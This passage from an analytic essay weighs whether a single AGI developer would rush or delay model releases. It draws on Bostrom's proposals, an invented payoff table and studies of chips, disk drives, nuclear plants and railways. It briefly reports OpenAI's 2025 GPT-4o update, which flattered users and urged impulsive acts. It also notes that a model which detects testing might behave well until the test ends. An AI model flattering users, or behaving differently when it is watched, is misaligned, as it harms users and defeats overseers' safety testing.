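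Public shareholders may still be impatient. Bostrom asks how a company would explain on a quarterly earnings call that it had given up billions of dollars because its models might be conscious. A private company can choose investors who share its aims. One of Bostrom's solutions is a listed holding company that owns a large part of the developer, while the developer stays private. The developer would have fewer shareholders to persuade, but the holding company would still want growth.

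Worldwide shareholding is also meant to reduce rivalry, since a country that shares in AGI Corp's profits and decisions has less reason to build a competitor. Bostrom concedes that this would not make America's rivals abandon their own projects at present, partly because the United States might refuse to sell them its best models. If shareholding did slow those projects down, AGI Corp would be accepting pressure from shareholders in exchange for less pressure from rivals.

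That exchange depends on foreigners trusting the host country. Bostrom argues that American property law is a safer basis for trust than an American agreement with other governments. In the August 2025 version, he recalls that Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to keep cooperating fully on atomic energy after the war, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946, and Britain built its own bomb at great expense. One reader objected that under President Trump the United States could not credibly guarantee anything. Bostrom replied that foreign investors still wanted American assets, and that the yield on 30-year government bonds was not high by historical standards.

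Selling shares in an existing company would also enrich its founders. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* includes an objection from Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, that the plan would reward founders and early investors for having made AI more dangerous. The prospect of that reward could also make companies rush before the monopoly exists. If they expect the government to choose one of them and let its founders keep their shares, each has a reason to be in the lead when the government chooses.

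### Whether release teaches safety

Some defenders of commercial release, OpenAI more than Bostrom, add that developers learn about safety from customers. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* reported that releasing its models had taught the company far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. People often misused the models in ways other than those it had feared most. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes the stronger claim that if AI improves in steps, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because lessons from one system help make the next one safe and society has time to adapt.

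If OpenAI is right, some early releases are justified on safety grounds alone and don't result from product pressure. But OpenAI earns money from releases, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

An episode from 2025 supports the argument only in part, because the public exposed a fault in a model that favourable ratings from users had helped to get released. On April 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. It began to withdraw the update three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained about the fault, which OpenAI's own evaluations had missed. Some testers had said before the release that the model seemed slightly "off", but the company launched it because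 users in trials had rated it well.

A developer can also learn from use without selling anything. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave staff limited access to a model that could work alone for long periods, and found failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added safeguards before letting staff use the model again. Staff are unlikely to show how a stranger would misuse a model, but a single developer could invite several thousand outsiders to use it for free. The developer would learn much of what it could learn from paying customers, without coming to depend on their money.

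Learning by release works best when the developer can undo the damage. OpenAI could withdraw a flattering chatbot in three days, but no developer can recall published weights. OpenAI accepts that a future model's risks may outweigh its benefits, in which case it might restrict the model to trusted users or release tools the model had made rather than the model itself. The case for learning by release therefore supports small, reversible releases more than it supports selling to as many customers as possible.

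### Why one company could withhold a harmful product

Suppose a product would do serious harm but earn $6 billion a year. If three companies could sell it and share the market equally, one that refused would give up $2 billion a year, and the other two would sell it anyway. If a sole developer refused, nobody could buy it. Bostrom treats this as a reason to have one company, or at least very few, if it matters that the developer can influence AI's effects on the world. He makes a similar argument about pausing development.

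In this example the sole developer would give up the whole $6 billion, so refusing would do more good but also cost more. The developer would need a reason to accept that loss. Bostrom thinks AGI Corp's products might change the world so much that its shareholders would care about more than their profits. This is plausible for a catastrophe that would hit everyone, including shareholders. It's less plausible for harm to people who own no shares. Share ownership is very unequal, and Bostrom notes that the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the publicly traded shares held in the country.

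Bostrom adds that even ordinary American boards can look beyond immediate profit, and that a public benefit charter would give directors more freedom to do so. But Lévesque found that financial interests prevailed under every legal form she compared, so directors might not use that freedom.

### A regulator as the brake

Bostrom relies on the host government's restraint as well as the company's. In his replies to readers on LessWrong, he describes a "dual veto", under which a model goes ahead only if both the company and the government favour it, whereas a state project needs only the government's approval. The arrangement resembles drug approval, where companies want to sell new drugs quickly but need a regulator's permission.

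Regulation could substitute for financial independence. If a developer wanted to cut a test short to pay its bills, the regulator, which doesn't owe the money, could insist on the full test. The developer would still feel the pressure but could not act on it.

Bostrom expects advanced AI to change faster than governments can write rules, so he thinks effective oversight may require unusually close ties between the company and the government. He suggests regular meetings with a task force of experts and senior officials, government representatives inside the company, or a board that continuously monitors it. Officials this close to the company would learn of problems sooner than an outside agency would, but they might also come to see a planned release as partly their own project and be slower to stop it.

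### When the regulator needs the company

A regulator that oversees several developers can compare them. If one company says a safety test would take a year, the regulator can ask why another finished it in three months. A regulator with only one developer to oversee could not make that comparison, and most of the people who understand frontier models would work for the company it regulates. Government departments would probably use the same company's models, so an order to switch off a faulty one could interrupt the government's own work.

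The American defence industry shows that this dependence can be mutual. Bostrom points out that the government has great power over its weapons makers because it is their main customer, places staff in their plants, and can compel them to put its orders first. The companies have protected themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading factories across important political districts. Bostrom mentions these tactics as defences against expropriation, but AGI Corp could also use them against a regulator that wanted to delay a model.

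Some of his protections for investors have a similar weakness. He wants political and economic elites to own shares so they will oppose a seizure of the company. But they would also lose money from a long delay, and could use the same influence to oppose it. A year's ban on selling a finished model might cost shareholders as much as a special tax, and they could claim it broke the government's promise to respect their property.

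The host government would have money at stake too. Suppose a six-month delay cost AGI Corp $50 billion in profit. At the American federal corporate tax rate of 21%, the Treasury would lose $10.5 billion. If the government also owned 5% of the company, its share of the lost after-tax profit would be about $2 billion more. Most of its financial interest in an early release would therefore come from the tax.

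A government shareholding of this size has been under discussion. Moon (2026), in Engadget, relays a Financial Times report that Sam Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to American sovereign funds. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, notes that such a stake raises questions about regulatory conflicts. President Trump had already shown interest that June in government stakes as a way to make the American people rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). A president who had promised voters that wealth would find it harder to support a regulator who delayed the company's best product.

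### How to make the brake more reliable

Defenders of the design can answer that a government loses more from an accident than the company does. A delay that cost the Treasury $12.5 billion would still be worthwhile if it prevented $30 billion of damage to the country. The host government therefore has a reason for caution that shareholders lack. However, it may care less about damage abroad, and its officials may give more weight to certain revenue than to uncertain damage.

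Legislators could also keep the regulator and its staff from having a financial stake in the company. They could fix the regulator's budget for several years, so that neither the company's sales nor the Treasury's needs affected it, and bar staff from owning the company's shares or working for the company soon after leaving the regulator. With its own computing and researchers, the regulator could test models without relying on the company's results. These measures would protect the regulator from the company better than from the government, which could still replace its head or change the law.

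A public benefit charter would also give outsiders some power. Bostrom says foreign governments could sue in American courts if the company neglected its public mission. A lawsuit would probably take too long to stop a particular release, but the prospect of one might make directors more careful.

Another proposal, from a reader of Bostrom's paper on LessWrong, is that the leaders of an AGI project should permanently give up the chance of owning more than a few million dollars. They would then gain little personally from an early release, but the reader worried that richer people might control them more easily.

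Foreign governments could provide a further check. Bostrom notes that they could keep AGI Corp's products out of their countries until the company obeyed local law. Most of the company's taxes would go to the United States, so other governments would lose less revenue by waiting. But only the American government could order the company to stop training its next model in the United States.

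## How rivals and shortage of money each change the best release date

A developer choosing a release date weighs the harm that another three months of testing would prevent against the cost of the delay. Rivals and unpaid bills raise that cost, and economists have worked out how this happens in other industries. An invented example shows what their results mean for a single developer.

Suppose a developer has finished a model that would be worth 100 to it if nothing went wrong. If the developer releases the model at once, its expected losses from lawsuits, refunds and lost customers are 30. As testers find and fix faults, this expected harm falls to 18 after one quarter, then to 10, 6, 4 and 3 over the next four quarters. But each quarter of delay also reduces the value of the release by 5%, because the model ages and the income arrives later. After t quarters of testing, the release is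 worth (100 − harm) × 0.95^t.

One column of the table shows this payoff for a developer with no rivals and plenty of money. Each of the other columns changes one thing: a rival may take the whole market, money runs short, or the payoff includes harm to other people.

| Quarters of testing | Harm to the developer | No rivals, well funded | Rival may take everything | Money runs short | Everyone's harm counted |
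|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 70.0 | **70.0** | 70.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 18 | 77.9 | 62.3 | **77.9** | 43.7 |
| 2 | 10 | **81.2** | 52.0 | 66.2 | 63.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 80.6 | 41.3 | 50.6 | 70.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 78.2 | 32.0 | 33.2 | **71.7** |
| 5 | 3 | 75.1 | 24.6 | 15.1 | 70.4 |

### The value of waiting

With no rivals and enough money, the developer does best to release after two quarters. The second quarter of testing reduces expected harm by 8 and loses 4.5 in value. A third would reduce harm by only 4 and lose 4.7 in value. Someone who cared only about safety would test for at least five quarters, because the harm keeps falling. Even this developer is therefore under some product pressure, simply because it owns something it could sell.

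The value of waiting is economists' term for the gain from learning more before making a decision that is hard to undo. In a numerical example from Boyle and Guthrie (2001), *Investment, Uncertainty, and Liquidity*, a firm can pay a nonrefundable $100 at any time for a project whose value rises and falls unpredictably. If the project is worth $150 today, the firm could make $50 by investing now. But the value might drop next month, and a firm that had waited would avoid the loss. With the interest rate and volatility that Boyle and Guthrie assume, a well-funded firm should wait until the project is worth about $220. With half the volatility, their formula gives a threshold of $150.

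Waiting is therefore most valuable when a developer knows little about what its model will do and can't reverse the release, for example because it is publishing the weights.

### When a rival may get there first

Now suppose that in each quarter there is a 20% chance that a rival releases first and takes the entire market. After one quarter of testing, the release is still worth 77.9 if no rival has appeared, but the chance of that is only 80%, so the expected payoff is 62.3. The developer does better to release at once for 70, even though it expects 30 of harm. Any risk above about 4% a quarter would lead the developer to cut its testing from two quarters to one, and above about 10% it would not test at all.

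These figures are based on a winner-take-all market. If the rival took only 25% of the value, the developer would test for one quarter even with the 20% risk, and testing for two quarters would be almost as good.

The example treats the rival's timing as a matter of luck, but a real rival would choose its date too. *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981) describes a technology that becomes cheaper to install over time, but that lets a firm profit at its rival's expense by adopting it first. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) studied preemption, or acting early so that a rival can't act first, in this setting. They found that with two firms, the threat of preemption removes the advantage of being first. Each firm is willing to move a little earlier than the other until the leader has given up so much by hurrying that it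 does no better than the follower. They found that this result does not hold in general for more than two firms.

In the release example, competing to release first can leave both developers worse off. Suppose two identical developers would split the market if they released together, but otherwise the first to release would take all of it. If both tested for two quarters, each would get 40.6. But either could get 77.9 by releasing a quarter earlier, and the other could then get 70 by releasing immediately. They end up releasing together without testing, and each gets 35.

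Fudenberg and Tirole found an exception that matters for the case for a monopoly. If the gain from going first is small enough, both firms adopting late is an equilibrium, meaning that neither would do better by changing only its own date. In the release example, both developers could wait the full two quarters if a one-quarter head start brought less than 52% of the market and a two-quarter head start less than 58%. Amodei's hope that he and Hassabis could "work out" their rivalry is more realistic in such a market than in one where the first seller takes everything.

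A government could also try to lower the reward for being first without creating a monopoly. In a model by Hopenhayn and Squintani, weaker patent rights reduce competition between researchers, so firms postpone patenting, and welfare can rise by 46%. AI developers rely less on patents than on secrecy and computing power, so a comparable policy might require them to share some advances or license them to competitors.

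Rivals that are far behind may exert little pressure. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of economic theory and evidence on competition and innovation, describes models of patent races in which experience matters and luck plays little part. Firms in these models compete hardest when they are close together. A firm that falls far enough behind gives up, and the leader can carry on as if it were alone. When discovery depends more on luck, a follower can overtake the leader, and in some models it works harder because it has more ground to make up. A joint project whose only competitors were outside the treaty and years behind might therefore face almost no pressure from rivals. If those competitors were only a few months behind, it could face nearly as much as a company does now.

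### When the money runs short

In the next case, the developer again has no rival, but it has only enough cash for one quarter of testing. Each further quarter costs it 15 in emergency finance, perhaps because lenders charge high interest or it must sell shares cheaply. Releasing after one quarter is still worth 77.9, but releasing after two is now worth 66.2. The developer therefore releases after one quarter, when with enough money it would test for two, even though it has no rival.

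When the cash runs out matters as much as how much emergency finance costs. A developer with enough cash for two quarters would keep to its original date. One that needed emergency finance from the first day would release at once, like the developer facing a 20% risk from rivals. Emergency finance doesn't have to be very expensive to change the release date, since any charge above 3.3 makes the second quarter of testing unprofitable.

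Boyle and Guthrie's published paper (2003) concludes that the threat of a future shortage of funds encourages a firm to invest earlier than would otherwise be best. In the working paper version, a firm that can use only its own cash, and has exactly the $100 it needs, should invest when the project is worth $141 instead of waiting until it is worth $220. If it waits, a bad month might leave it with less than $100 and unable to invest. A firm with $250 still hurries slightly and invests at $200. Firms hurry more when their income is less steady.

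In the model, the firm can relieve this pressure by hedging, which means signing a financial contract that pays out when its other income falls. Hedging reduces the risk of running short of money, so the firm can wait longer to release. An AI developer could get a similar benefit from a committed line of credit or secure revenue.

The result applies to AI with one complication. The firm in the model spends money when it acts, as a developer does when it starts a training run. A shortage of money might make the developer start a run early, while it can still pay, or prevent the run altogether, so the effect on how fast the developer advances is uncertain. But releasing a finished AI model brings money in, so a shortage mostly encourages earlier release.

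The model also assumes that the firm can't borrow or sell shares, though Boyle and Guthrie say their results require only that finance might be limited. That assumption fits Anthropic poorly, since it can sell shares on the stock market. It might fit a joint project better. If a treaty fixed the members' contributions and forbade the project to borrow, the project could run out of money in the middle of a test even though its members were among the world's richest countries.

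### When other people bear the harm

So far the developer has counted only harm to itself. Suppose the total harm, including harm to everyone else, is three times as large. An immediate release would then cause 90 of harm and be worth 10 to society. The best date for society is after four quarters, when the release is worth 71.7. A developer with no rivals and plenty of money would still release after two quarters, because it ignores two-thirds of the harm.

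In this example, society gets most of the possible benefit when the developer has no rivals and plenty of money. It gets 10 from the developer that fears a rival, 43.7 from the one that is short of money, and 63.2 from the rich monopolist. The last figure is 8.5 below the maximum, and more money would not raise it, because the rich monopolist already releases on the date that suits it best.

This calculation leaves out benefits to other people, which the developer ignores when it can't charge for them. If users gained another 100 beyond what they paid, the best date for society would be after three quarters instead of four. If the ratio of other people's benefits to the developer's were the same as the ratio for harms, the best date would be after two quarters, which is when the monopolist releases. So the monopolist releases too early only if other people bear a larger share of the harm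 than they receive of the benefit. That seems likely for a catastrophe, where most of the victims may not be customers. It's less clear for a medical model that makes occasional mistakes but saves many lives.

If a law made the developer pay for all the harm, the developer's own best choice would be to wait four quarters. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so the law would work poorly for the largest disasters. Governments that owned a joint project might count harm to their own citizens even without such a law. If two-thirds of the total harm fell on the project and its members' citizens, and the directors counted all of that, they would wait three quarters.

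Software is a milder example of a monopolist releasing too much because others bear the harm. In *The neo-Luddite's lament*, Ellison and Fudenberg (2000) consider upgrades that can open files from the old version but produce files the old version can't open. Each customer who upgrades makes the old version less useful to everyone who keeps it. The paper shows that a monopoly supplier may introduce more upgrades than is best for society. One reason is that the harm to the customer who is just willing to upgrade can differ from the harm to the average customer. Another is that the supplier can't commit to holding an upgrade back, because once the upgrade exists it will want to sell it to new customers. A single AI developer could face the same temptation with a model it had promised to keep for internal use.

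### Whether a monopolist wants a new product at all

The release example begins with a finished model, but a developer must first decide to build one. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less reason to develop a new product than a newcomer does, because the product's profits would replace profits the monopolist already earns. Gilbert, following the economist Jean Tirole, calls this the replacement effect.

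Suppose a monopolist earns 60 from its old model, and a new one would earn 100 and make the old one worthless. The monopolist would gain 40 by building it, whereas a newcomer with no old model would gain 100. If the new model costs 50 to build, only the newcomer builds it.

The replacement effect can also delay release. If the finished model in the release example displaced 60 of existing profit, and that profit faded at the same 5% a quarter, the monopolist would gain only 40 but risk the same harm. It would then do best to test for four quarters instead of two. If people got the same value from the old model as the monopolist did, the best date for society would also move, to at least five quarters, and the monopolist would still release too early.

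Arrow's argument applies most directly to cheaper ways of making an existing product. Gilbert explains that new products are harder to analyse because a monopolist may be able to sell the old and new ones together to different customers. In the example above, if the monopolist kept 20 of its old profit by offering the old model at a low price, it would gain 60 from the new one, so it would spend the 50 to build it. The effect Arrow describes is strongest when the new product makes the old one obsolete. A new AI model may make the old one obsolete for difficult work but not for simple tasks.

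Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that large firms were often better at innovating than small competitive ones. They can keep more of the profit from a discovery, and steady earnings help them pay for research. Size also makes some improvements more valuable. Saving one cent per answer is worth $10 million to a developer whose models give a billion answers, and $1 billion to one whose models give a hundred billion. A single developer that served the whole market would therefore have a strong reason to make its models cheaper to run, but it could do that without releasing a more capable one.

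Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, argues that Arrow's and Schumpeter's views are compatible. A firm has the most reason to innovate when doing so would win or protect profitable sales and when it can keep much of the benefit. A single developer with a legal monopoly could keep the benefit, because nobody would be allowed to copy its best models. But it would have few sales to win from rivals, and it would keep most of its customers even if it built nothing new. Shapiro's reasoning suggests that such a developer could profit from innovating but would be in less of a hurry to do it.

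Shapiro also thinks Schumpeter's point about finance matters much less now that investors readily fund new companies. Gilbert's later book, *Innovation Matters* (2020), finds no evidence that monopolies invest more in research because their earnings are steadier. Even if both are right, steady earnings could still let a developer test for longer, since a firm can spend the same amount on research and release the results later.

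A monopolist has a stronger reason to innovate if someone else might enter its market. Gilbert describes a 1982 model he built with David Newbery. Suppose a monopolist earns 100. If an entrant patented a competing technology, the monopolist's profit would drop to 40 and the entrant would earn 35. The entrant would pay up to 35 for the patent, but the monopolist would pay up to 60 to keep the entrant out. The monopolist can outbid the entrant because competition would reduce total profit from 100 to 75.

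The result depends on three strong assumptions: the firm that spends most wins the patent, there is no other way into the market, and the entrant cannot sell the patent to the monopolist. If the entrant could sell, both would gain from a deal at any price between 35 and 60. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, replied that when research may fail, the established firm wins the patent less than half the time. Her earlier work, as Gilbert recounts it, derives this for inventions large enough to make the old technology irrelevant. For such inventions the replacement effect returns, because a monopolist whose rivals may fail has less reason to hurry to replace its own technology.

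A monopolist that innovates to keep rivals out may not release what it develops. Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017) point out that in Gilbert and Newbery's model, the monopolist can end up holding patents it doesn't use. For AI, the threat of entry might push a single developer to train stronger models without releasing them. An enforceable ban on training by anyone else would remove that pressure, but some would remain if other countries could evade the ban.

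### Competing with past sales

Even without rivals, a firm that sells long-lasting products competes with the copies it has already sold. Suppose a software company earns $1 billion by selling permanent copies of a program to a million businesses for $1,000 each. The next year, those businesses need nothing more from it, so it must find new buyers or release a version good enough to make the old customers pay again. Project Syndicate's *The Operating System That Stole Christmas* describes how the copies of Windows that Microsoft sold in 2007 competed with those it had sold in 2006, so it needed upgrades to earn its full monopoly profit.

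The idea goes back to *Durability and Monopoly* (Coase, 1972), which applied it to price. A monopolist that has sold to the keenest buyers will want to cut its price to reach the rest. Buyers who expect the cut will wait for it, so the monopolist can't charge much even at the start. *Antitrust Perspectives for Durable-Goods Markets* (Waldman, 2004) explains that the problem arises because the seller, once paid, ignores any loss that its later decisions cause to the owners of old copies.

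Waldman suspects that this seldom causes trouble with prices, because a seller can promise in a contract not to cut them or build a reputation for keeping them high. He thinks it is more likely to affect research and new products, because promises about those are harder to put in a contract. A developer that sold a model outright might therefore replace it sooner than it would have if it could have made a binding promise at the time of sale, and customers who expected this would pay less for the model.

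A product's durability can also slow its seller down. *Production Capacity for Durable Goods* (2001) concludes that a monopolist competing with its own future sales is "the slowest to market of all", because selling slowly keeps the price up. This result is about how fast the monopolist supplies an existing product, and it could still introduce a new version quickly.

Leasing removes most of the problem, because the seller still owns the old copies and loses income if it makes them obsolete. Subscriptions work similarly. If the million businesses each paid $300 a year instead of buying copies, and all of them stayed, the company would take in $300 million the next year without releasing anything. A new version would bring in only whatever extra they would pay for it.

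AI developers mostly sell access to models on their own servers, charging by subscription or by usage. This pressure should therefore be weaker for them than it was for Microsoft, though their customers can still leave. The pressure would be much stronger for a developer that sold permanent copies of its models' weights, because each buyer might never pay again.

### What to measure in a real developer

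These results depend heavily on how fast an unreleased model loses value. If the loss in the release example were 1% a quarter instead of 5%, the unrivalled developer would test for five quarters. At 10%, it would test for one. At 47%, the rate at which Epoch AI found prices falling, it would release at once. A monopolist's model should hold its value better than that, partly because some of the fall in prices comes from lower running costs, which help the developer too. A developer's sales records would give a better figure, because they would show how much each model earned in each quarter after its release and how many customers left when a new model was late.

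An outsider judging whether a developer would have to release a product to pay its bills would need to know when its cash would run out if it launched nothing new, and the interest rate at which it could borrow before then. Anthropic's prospectus gives some of this information for the whole company, but not for a particular release. The directors' estimates of when a rival might catch up would also help, because directors act on what they expect, even if they are wrong. If a developer with years of cash and no close rival still shortened its tests, the cause would have to be something else, such as shareholders, a product that was quickly becoming outdated, or public demand.

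The share of harm that the developer would bear is harder to estimate. Insurance policies and past court settlements give some idea for ordinary accidents, but they are little help with disasters that would bankrupt both the developer and its insurer.

The estimate of how much harm another quarter of testing would prevent may be the least reliable. A developer could count the serious faults its testers found each week, and later the faults that appeared after release but that longer testing would probably have caught. If the weekly count fell steadily towards zero, a few more months would probably add little. But the worst faults may be so rare that testers find none in a year, and a model that can detect a test might behave well until it is over. Measured harm could then fall as neatly as it does in the table while the real danger hardly changed.

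## What studies of industries find about monopoly, innovation and safety

In economic theory, a monopolist has reasons both to hurry and to wait, and only records from real industries can show which are stronger. Economists have often measured how competition affects innovation, which bears on how fast a single developer would advance, but they have studied its effect on safety much less. The most useful safety studies look at nuclear plants and railways, where new private owners seemed to have more to gain from skimping on safety.

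### Patents in British industry

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship*, studied 311 companies on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. They measured competition by profit margins, reasoning that strong competition keeps margins thin. Innovation was highest where competition was moderate and lower at both extremes, which is the inverted U of the title. The peak came at a margin of about 5% of sales. Their estimates imply that an industry with 10% margins would produce about 36% fewer weighted patents than one at the peak.

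Innovation can also change margins, for example when a successful inventor drives its rivals out. To deal with this, Aghion and colleagues used changes in competition caused by government policy, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatisations and the European single market. The curve kept nearly the same shape. It also appeared when they measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, but that sample was too small for a statistically significant result.

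They explain the curve by how close firms are to each other in technology. Suppose an industry has two firms, and a firm with better technology than its rival earns 100 while the rival earns nothing. If two firms with equal technology avoid undercutting each other, each earns 50 and would gain another 50 by pulling ahead. If they undercut each other until neither makes a profit, pulling ahead would gain either firm 100. Competition therefore gives firms with equal technology more reason to innovate. But it discourages a firm that has fallen behind, because catching up would earn it 50 if the firms then avoided undercutting each other, and nothing if they didn't. As competition increases, more industries end up with a leader and a discouraged follower, and innovation falls.

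Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close together, so this account implies that their rivalry speeds up all three and that a monopoly would slow development. Their position on the curve is less clear. Anthropic and OpenAI lose money, which would put them beyond perfect competition on a scale based on margins, but much of their spending is on future models. The study also measured margins rather than numbers of firms, so it provides little evidence about an industry with one firm and a ban on entry.

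### Intel without AMD

In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) studied Intel and AMD, which then sold 95% of the processors in personal computers. They built a model of the two companies and their customers, fitted it to prices, costs, market shares and chip speeds from 1993 to 2004, and ran it without AMD to see what Intel would have done alone. In that simulation, Intel's chips improved 4.2% faster, but prices were 50% higher and customers were worse off by $12 billion a year.

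The small gain in speed was expensive. In the simulation, Intel alone invested about $1.7 billion a quarter, twice what the two companies together invested when they competed. Intel invested more because, like Microsoft with Windows, it had to compete with its own past sales. Processors hardly wear out, and in 2004, 82% of computer purchases replaced an older machine. Intel could also charge more for the improvement than a company with a rival could.

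Customers got less use out of the faster progress because higher prices led them to keep their old chips until new ones were much better. The average upgrade improved quality by 410% under monopoly, compared with 261% under competition. A single AI developer could similarly advance faster while most people used older models.

But Goettler and Gordon's result reverses under conditions that look more like the AI market. If first-time buyers arrived fast enough, a monopolist could grow without persuading old customers to upgrade, and competition would produce faster innovation. Competition would also produce faster innovation if customers cared a lot about quality and little about price. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, which suggests many new customers. AI customers also mostly pay for continued access rather than buying a product once. A sole AI developer would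 therefore have less need than Intel to keep improving its product.

How far one firm is ahead of the other also affects innovation. In one version of the model, two equally capable firms could not learn from each other's advances. One eventually fell so far behind that it gave up, and the leader cut its research. The leader then innovated less than a monopolist would have, because the weak rival still held its prices down. When the firms could learn a moderate amount from each other, neither gave up, and at best they innovated 11% faster than a monopolist. A joint project might therefore move more slowly with a weak competitor outside the treaty than with a strong competitor or none.

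These results all come from simulation, since nobody has observed Intel without AMD. Goettler and Gordon also simulated a market in which AMD had never existed, which is different from one in which a government merges several existing companies.

### Why disk-drive makers were slow to switch

Makers of hard disk drives repeatedly had to move to smaller disks, for example from 5.25 inches to 3.5 inches as desktop computers changed. In a draft study of these transitions, Igami (2013) reports that only about half of the established manufacturers ever moved to the next size, and those that did moved about two years later than newcomers. The whole industry knew which sizes were coming, so the established manufacturers did not lack the idea.

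Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator’s Dilemma*, used a model of the industry from 1981 to 1998 to separate the possible reasons why established firms were late to the new drives. These firms could develop the drives more cheaply than newcomers, and they had a strong motive to get in first and keep newcomers out. They were late mainly because of the replacement effect, which accounts for at least 57% of the difference in innovation between them and newcomers.

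Many of the firms that waited went out of business as demand for the old drives shrank. A single developer that the law protected from newcomers would not face that risk, so it could wait longer. AT&T took decades to replace its telephone operators with automatic switches. The disk-drive study is more relevant to release decisions than the British patent study, because it measures when firms brought a known technology to market. It gives some reason to expect a monopolist to release late, but the delay it measured had nothing to do with testing for danger.

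Consolidation may slow innovation, and may even have most of its effect, before an industry becomes a monopoly. *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* studied the same industry between 1996 and 2016, when mergers and exits reduced about a dozen manufacturers to three. It found a plateau in the relation between competition and innovation, where more competition made little difference. The paper's simulations support blocking mergers once three or fewer firms remain. By that rule, merging the three leading American AI developers would be more consolidation than is good for the industry, though the simulations leave out any danger from the product.

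These studies disagree about monopoly partly because the firms had different reasons to keep improving. Intel had to win back its own customers, British firms wanted to escape close rivals, and disk-drive makers feared newcomers. All three reasons would be weaker for a sole AI developer with a growing market, subscription income and a legal ban on entry. It would probably advance more slowly than competing companies do, unless governments gave it much more money or told it to hurry. Forethought's plan to pay for much larger training runs would do both.

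### Nuclear plants that had to earn their money

A slower developer may still cut its tests short when a finished model could earn money. American nuclear power offers partial evidence on whether stronger financial incentives make companies less careful about safety. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that charged market prices for electricity. Some policymakers feared the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

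Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at reactors that utilities sold with changes at reactors they kept. A nationwide improvement would appear in both groups, so any difference should reflect the sales. Safety improved after the new owners took over. Hausman's (2014) article for the London School of Economics reports fewer fires, unplanned power changes and serious enforcement actions, and less radiation exposure for workers. The plants also produced more electricity, which could have been expected to cause more accidents.

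Unsafe events were rare, so her estimates are imprecise. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. It is uncertain whether safety improved, but neither side found the decline policymakers had feared.

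Hausman's explanation is that accidents cost the new owners money. If a reactor earns $1 million a day above its running costs, a fault that shuts it for 30 days would lose the owner $30 million, so it would be worth spending $5 million on maintenance to prevent the fault. A regulated utility may have had less reason to prevent faults, because its regulator set prices to cover its costs. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, describes how this can lead a monopoly to neglect its operations, since its profit depends on how much capital it has invested rather than how well it runs its plants. A joint project funded by member contributions would be under no pressure to sell, but it could have the same weakness, because it might lose nothing when its model failed.

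This mechanism depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner could keep earning money from a faulty reactor. Hausman also warns that her results may not hold for a plant near closure, because its owner has little future income to protect and might skip repairs. An AI project whose exclusive licence was about to expire could be in a similar position. Forethought wants at least a short-term monopoly, so the end of that monopoly might be particularly risky.

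### British railways after privatisation

The British government began replacing the state railway, British Rail, with about 100 separate organisations in April 1994. The whole network changed at once, leaving no unchanged railways for comparison, so Evans (2007), in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, compared accidents after privatisation with the number expected if British Rail's long decline in accident rates had continued. *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (OECD, 2010), also by Evans, gives the results for nine or ten years after privatisation.

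| Type of accident | Expected number | Actual number | Difference | Standard error of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents to individuals, such as being struck by a train | 319 | 209 | −110 | 26 |
| Fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns | 10.8 | 9 | −1.8 | 5.0 |
| Fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles | 43.5 | 28 | −15.5 | 11.4 |
| Significant train accidents, mostly non-fatal | 1,146 | 915 | −231 | 55 |

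Every type of accident was less common than expected from the old trend. For accidents to individuals and significant train accidents, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence on fatal train collisions and derailments is much weaker, because there were so few that the risk could have risen by half without the study detecting it. They killed 59 people, more than the expected 39.6, largely because 31 died at Ladbroke Grove in 1999. A later analysis by Evans found that deaths from such accidents had continued their long-term decline.

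Evans's method assumes that British Rail would have kept improving at its old rate, which nobody can check. Governments that restructured their railways generally spent much more on safety regulation. The British record therefore doesn't show how private operators would have performed without closer supervision. Similar evidence is scarce. The OECD report describes a review of privatisation and health and safety that began with 13,532 possible studies from all industries and found only 11 that met its standards.

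American railroads were already private when their safety worsened in the 1960s. According to work by the economist Ian Savage, summarised in the OECD report, railroads in financial trouble spent too little on their track just as heavier freight cars came into use, and broken rails caused many more derailments. Safety improved after the government gave the companies more freedom over prices and traffic. Savage thinks this was partly because they could afford to invest again and partly because a stronger regulator made sure they did. His account fits the theory that an organisation short of cash takes risks it would otherwise avoid. It also suggests that secure revenue and regulation work better together than either does alone.

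### When safety work stops the sales

Preventing faults protects a reactor owner's income, but on a railway safety and income can conflict. In October 2000, a cracked rail broke under a train at Hatfield, north of London, killing four people. Railtrack, the private company that owned the track, had planned to replace the rail the following month. According to a commentary from the Evatt Foundation, it would probably have done so much sooner if the company and its engineers had been able to agree on a time during the busy summer. Gerald Corbett, who ran Railtrack, later told a committee of MPs that "there is a conflict between performance and safety".

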